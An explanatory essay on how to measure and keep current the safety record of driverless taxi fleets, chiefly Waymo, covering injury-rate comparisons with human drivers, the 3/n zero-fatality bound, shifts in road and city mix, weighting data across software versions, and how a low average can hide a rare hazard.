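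Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the crashes Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with passengers on board, and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human drivers' crashes.

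Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer because the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries. Jang's figures also suggest that the objection makes only a limited difference. If every Waymo carried passengers and injuries rose in proportion, from 28% of crashes to 44%, the injury rate would be about 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. This estimate is rough because it is based on 167 crashes and trips with passengers may follow different routes.

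Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of drivers in recent models. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference, although the study included only two Waymo injury claims. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

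### What a record without deaths proves

The 3/T rule for battery hours works for miles too. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is

e^(−r × n).

If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied it to driverless cars. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it at least matches that rate, a fleet has to drive

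3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12 and a half years. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, likewise call it impractical to prove safety by driving alone before a mass release.

A distance of 275 million miles is now manageable for a fleet already in service. Waymo had reported 220.6 million miles to the end of March 2026, and its cars drove another 50.7 million in the next three months, or 3.9 million a week, bringing the total to 271.3 million. At that pace they cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. The total must have passed 275 million in July, and would have reached about 350 million by the end of November if the pace held.

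That total does not by itself show that Waymo matches human drivers on deaths. The 3/n bound holds only if nobody died in the fleet's crashes, and Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. A single death raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the required distance to 435 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, but about 50 million miles without a fatal crash show only that the rate was below 6 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human figure.

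Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles. Waymo notes that US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts every crash involving one of its cars should compare itself with the second figure. The fatality rate of 1.09 is likewise a strict benchmark for a single fleet, because it counts a death once even if three vehicles were in the crash.

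### Four ways a correct rate goes out of date

The 3/n bound treats all n miles as equally risky. A new software release breaks that assumption overnight, as when Waymo's new prediction method led its cars to pass stopped school buses. The hub pools miles from all releases. Waymo argues that smaller groups would give less certain results and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. More than a third of the miles do date from the first half of 2026, but the pooled average still cannot reveal a problem in last month's release.

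How long it takes to test a new release depends on the standard it has to meet. To show that its rate of serious crashes is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, it must drive 3 / 0.21, or about 14 million miles, without a serious crash. This takes less than four weeks if the whole fleet uses the release. Showing that it is no worse than Waymo's existing record of about 0.011 would take some 270 million miles without a serious crash, or 16 months, and Waymo will probably have replaced the release by then.

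New places and road types also change the average crash rate. If a hypothetical fleet has 1 crash per million miles on streets and 3 on freeways, its average rises as freeways make up a larger share of its miles.

| | Freeway share 5% | Freeway share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes from street driving | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 |
| Crashes from freeway driving | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | 0.30 × 3 = 0.90 |
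| Total per million miles | 1.10 | 1.60 |

The rate rises by 45% although no vehicle drives any worse. If new software also made driving 20% safer on both kinds of road, the rate would still rise, to 1.28, and a manager who looked only at the total might withdraw the software. If freeways were the safer roads, the same shift would make the fleet look safer even if its driving had not improved.

Waymo's mix of cities is changing in this way. Phoenix, where its injury rate is lower than in Los Angeles or San Francisco, accounted for 37% of all miles up to March 2026 but only 23% of those in the next quarter. If every city's rate stayed the same, the newer mix would raise the overall rate from 0.67 to about 0.70 injury crashes per million miles. This increase is small, and Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for location. The lack of freeway data matters more, because 271 million miles on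 streets are very weak evidence about closed freeway lanes.

Ageing is harder to see in a growing fleet because new cars keep joining, so most of the recorded miles come from fairly new sensors, brakes and tyres. If growth stops, the average age rises and the old rate understates the risk, as the average for the hypothetical parcel vans did by their fourth year. Waymo's public files list miles by location, not by vehicle age, so outsiders cannot check for this.

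Finally, the human crash rates used for comparison change over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US death rate of 1.13 per 100 million miles for 2018 and 1.34 for 2022. At the 2022 rate, Kalra and Paddock's calculation would require only 224 million miles without a death. The hub's data files from September 2025 were still labeled "2022benchmark". If the human injury crash rate has since fallen by 20%, Waymo's reduction would be 78% instead of 82%, so its main conclusion does not depend on an exact benchmark.

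Reporting rules can change too. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, such as those in which another vehicle hit the automated one and caused less than $1,000 of damage. No data on human drivers follow the same rule, so Waymo dropped its comparison of all crashes with any damage. If the old series had continued, it would have shown a drop in crashes even if the actual rate had stayed the same.

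### Keeping the rate current

Separate accident rates for each type of driving deal with most changes in exposure. In the invented fleet, the rates would stay at 1 and 3 whatever the share of freeway driving, and the operator could predict the new total before expanding. Popov and colleagues divide driving more finely, modeling accidents in eight states that combine intersection or open road, fast or slow, and braking for a hazard or not. They used recordings of human driving to estimate how cars move between these states. An operator could use its own recordings and recalculate the risk when the mix of driving changes.

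The disadvantage is that each group contains fewer crashes, which makes the figures for Atlanta and Austin weak evidence about Waymo's crash rates in those cities. Waymo's hub shows 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 in the 8.6 million miles driven there, and at that rate the chance of having none is 15%. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but according to Collision Repair Mag this result came from about 555,000 miles, enough for two or three crashes at the average human rate.

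Insurers have long handled sparse data by blending a group's own rate with the overall average:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate.

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of data. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. Austin had 10.15 reported crashes per million miles and the cities together 5.59. Austin's weight was only 0.115, so its estimate was 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1. Phoenix, with over six times the mileage, had a weight of 0.455. (These rates include trivial crashes, so they are not comparable with the hub's.)

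Jang's fuller model also treats each software version as a change in risk and predicts rates for cities without any Waymo data. For Boston, it gives a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. The wide interval is reasonable, because experience in other cities reveals little about Boston. The middle estimate of 1.2 is less believable, because all four existing cities had rates of 2.9 or more. The forecast probably omits the effect of the software version that most of the cars used. The model associates that version with a rate about six times as high, but this effect is doubtful because Waymo does not publish miles by version.

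An operator knows how many miles each software version has driven, and can decide explicitly how far to trust the data from before an update. In an invented example, the old software had 100 crashes in 100 million miles and the new software has had 4 in 2 million. Giving the old data a weight of one tenth means counting it as 10 crashes in 10 million miles.

| Weight of old data | Combined record | Crashes per million miles |
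|---|---|---|
| Full | 104 in 102 million miles | 1.02 |
| One tenth | 14 in 12 million miles | 1.17 |
| One hundredth | 5 in 3 million miles | 1.67 |
| None | 4 in 2 million miles | 2.00 |

There is no formula for how much weight to give data from earlier versions. The data deserve nearly full weight after a change to the passenger screen, but much less after a new method for predicting pedestrians is introduced, at least for crashes with pedestrians. Pooling all versions gives the earlier data full weight without a stated reason, whereas writing the weight down lets a reviewer challenge it.

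A test for a change in the crash rate calculates how likely the new crash count would be if the rate had stayed the same. At the old rate, the new software should have had 2 crashes in 2 million miles, and the chance of 4 or more is about 14%, which is too high to rule out chance. If the doubled rate continues, there will be about 12 crashes after 6 million miles instead of 6, and the chance of 12 or more at the old rate is about 2%. An operator who checks every week and reacts to anything below 5% can expect two or three false alarms a year, so repeated tests need a stricter threshold.

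Such tests work poorly for rare events. At Waymo's rate of serious crashes, it would take more than 500 million miles to expect 6 of them, so an operator has to watch more common events, such as minor collisions or hard braking. A test may also find no significant change because it had too little data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found no significant trend in incidents per mile for automated vehicles from 2020 to 2024. Yet over those four years, the estimated monthly decline of 0.023 incidents per million miles would add up to about two thirds of the average rate. The rate also combined incidents from several places with miles driven only in California.

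### How a low average can hide a serious hazard

A fleet's measured crash rate can be correct and far below the human rate even when the fleet has a fault that needs fixing. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's record develops a fault that makes it drive into road workers, causing one serious crash every 50 million miles. Its rate of serious crashes would rise from about 0.01 to 0.03 per million miles, still 85% below the human rate. But at 3.9 million miles a week, the fault would seriously injure or kill road workers about four times a year.

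Koopman and Widen criticise companies for presenting a better average record than human drivers' as proof of safety. They note that NHTSA decides whether a vehicle has a defect by looking for a specific behaviour that it can link to a pattern of losses, and has not historically weighed the vehicle's overall benefit. An average also doesn't show where the harm occurs. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district.

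Waymo accepts part of this argument. It states on its hub that the comparison does not establish whether the cars are safe enough, a question it answers in its safety case before each release. The average is still important evidence. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, replacing its trips with human driving on the same streets would injure more people, and a regulator who considered only the recalls would miss that.

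| Measure | Good for | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall crash rate compared with human drivers | Judging the net effect on injuries where the fleet already drives | A rare fault, or one in the latest software |
| The 3/n bound | Limiting the rate of an event that has not yet happened | Any change in conditions during the n miles |
| Rates by road type and software version | Predicting the effect of expansion and finding a bad release | Events too rare to appear in each group |
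| Counts of one behaviour, such as entering closed lanes | Finding a hazard and checking its repair | Behaviour nobody has thought to count |

Outsiders can calculate few of these rates for most companies, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a comparison. Teoh and colleagues read every crash description, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. The operators also supply the descriptions themselves. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.
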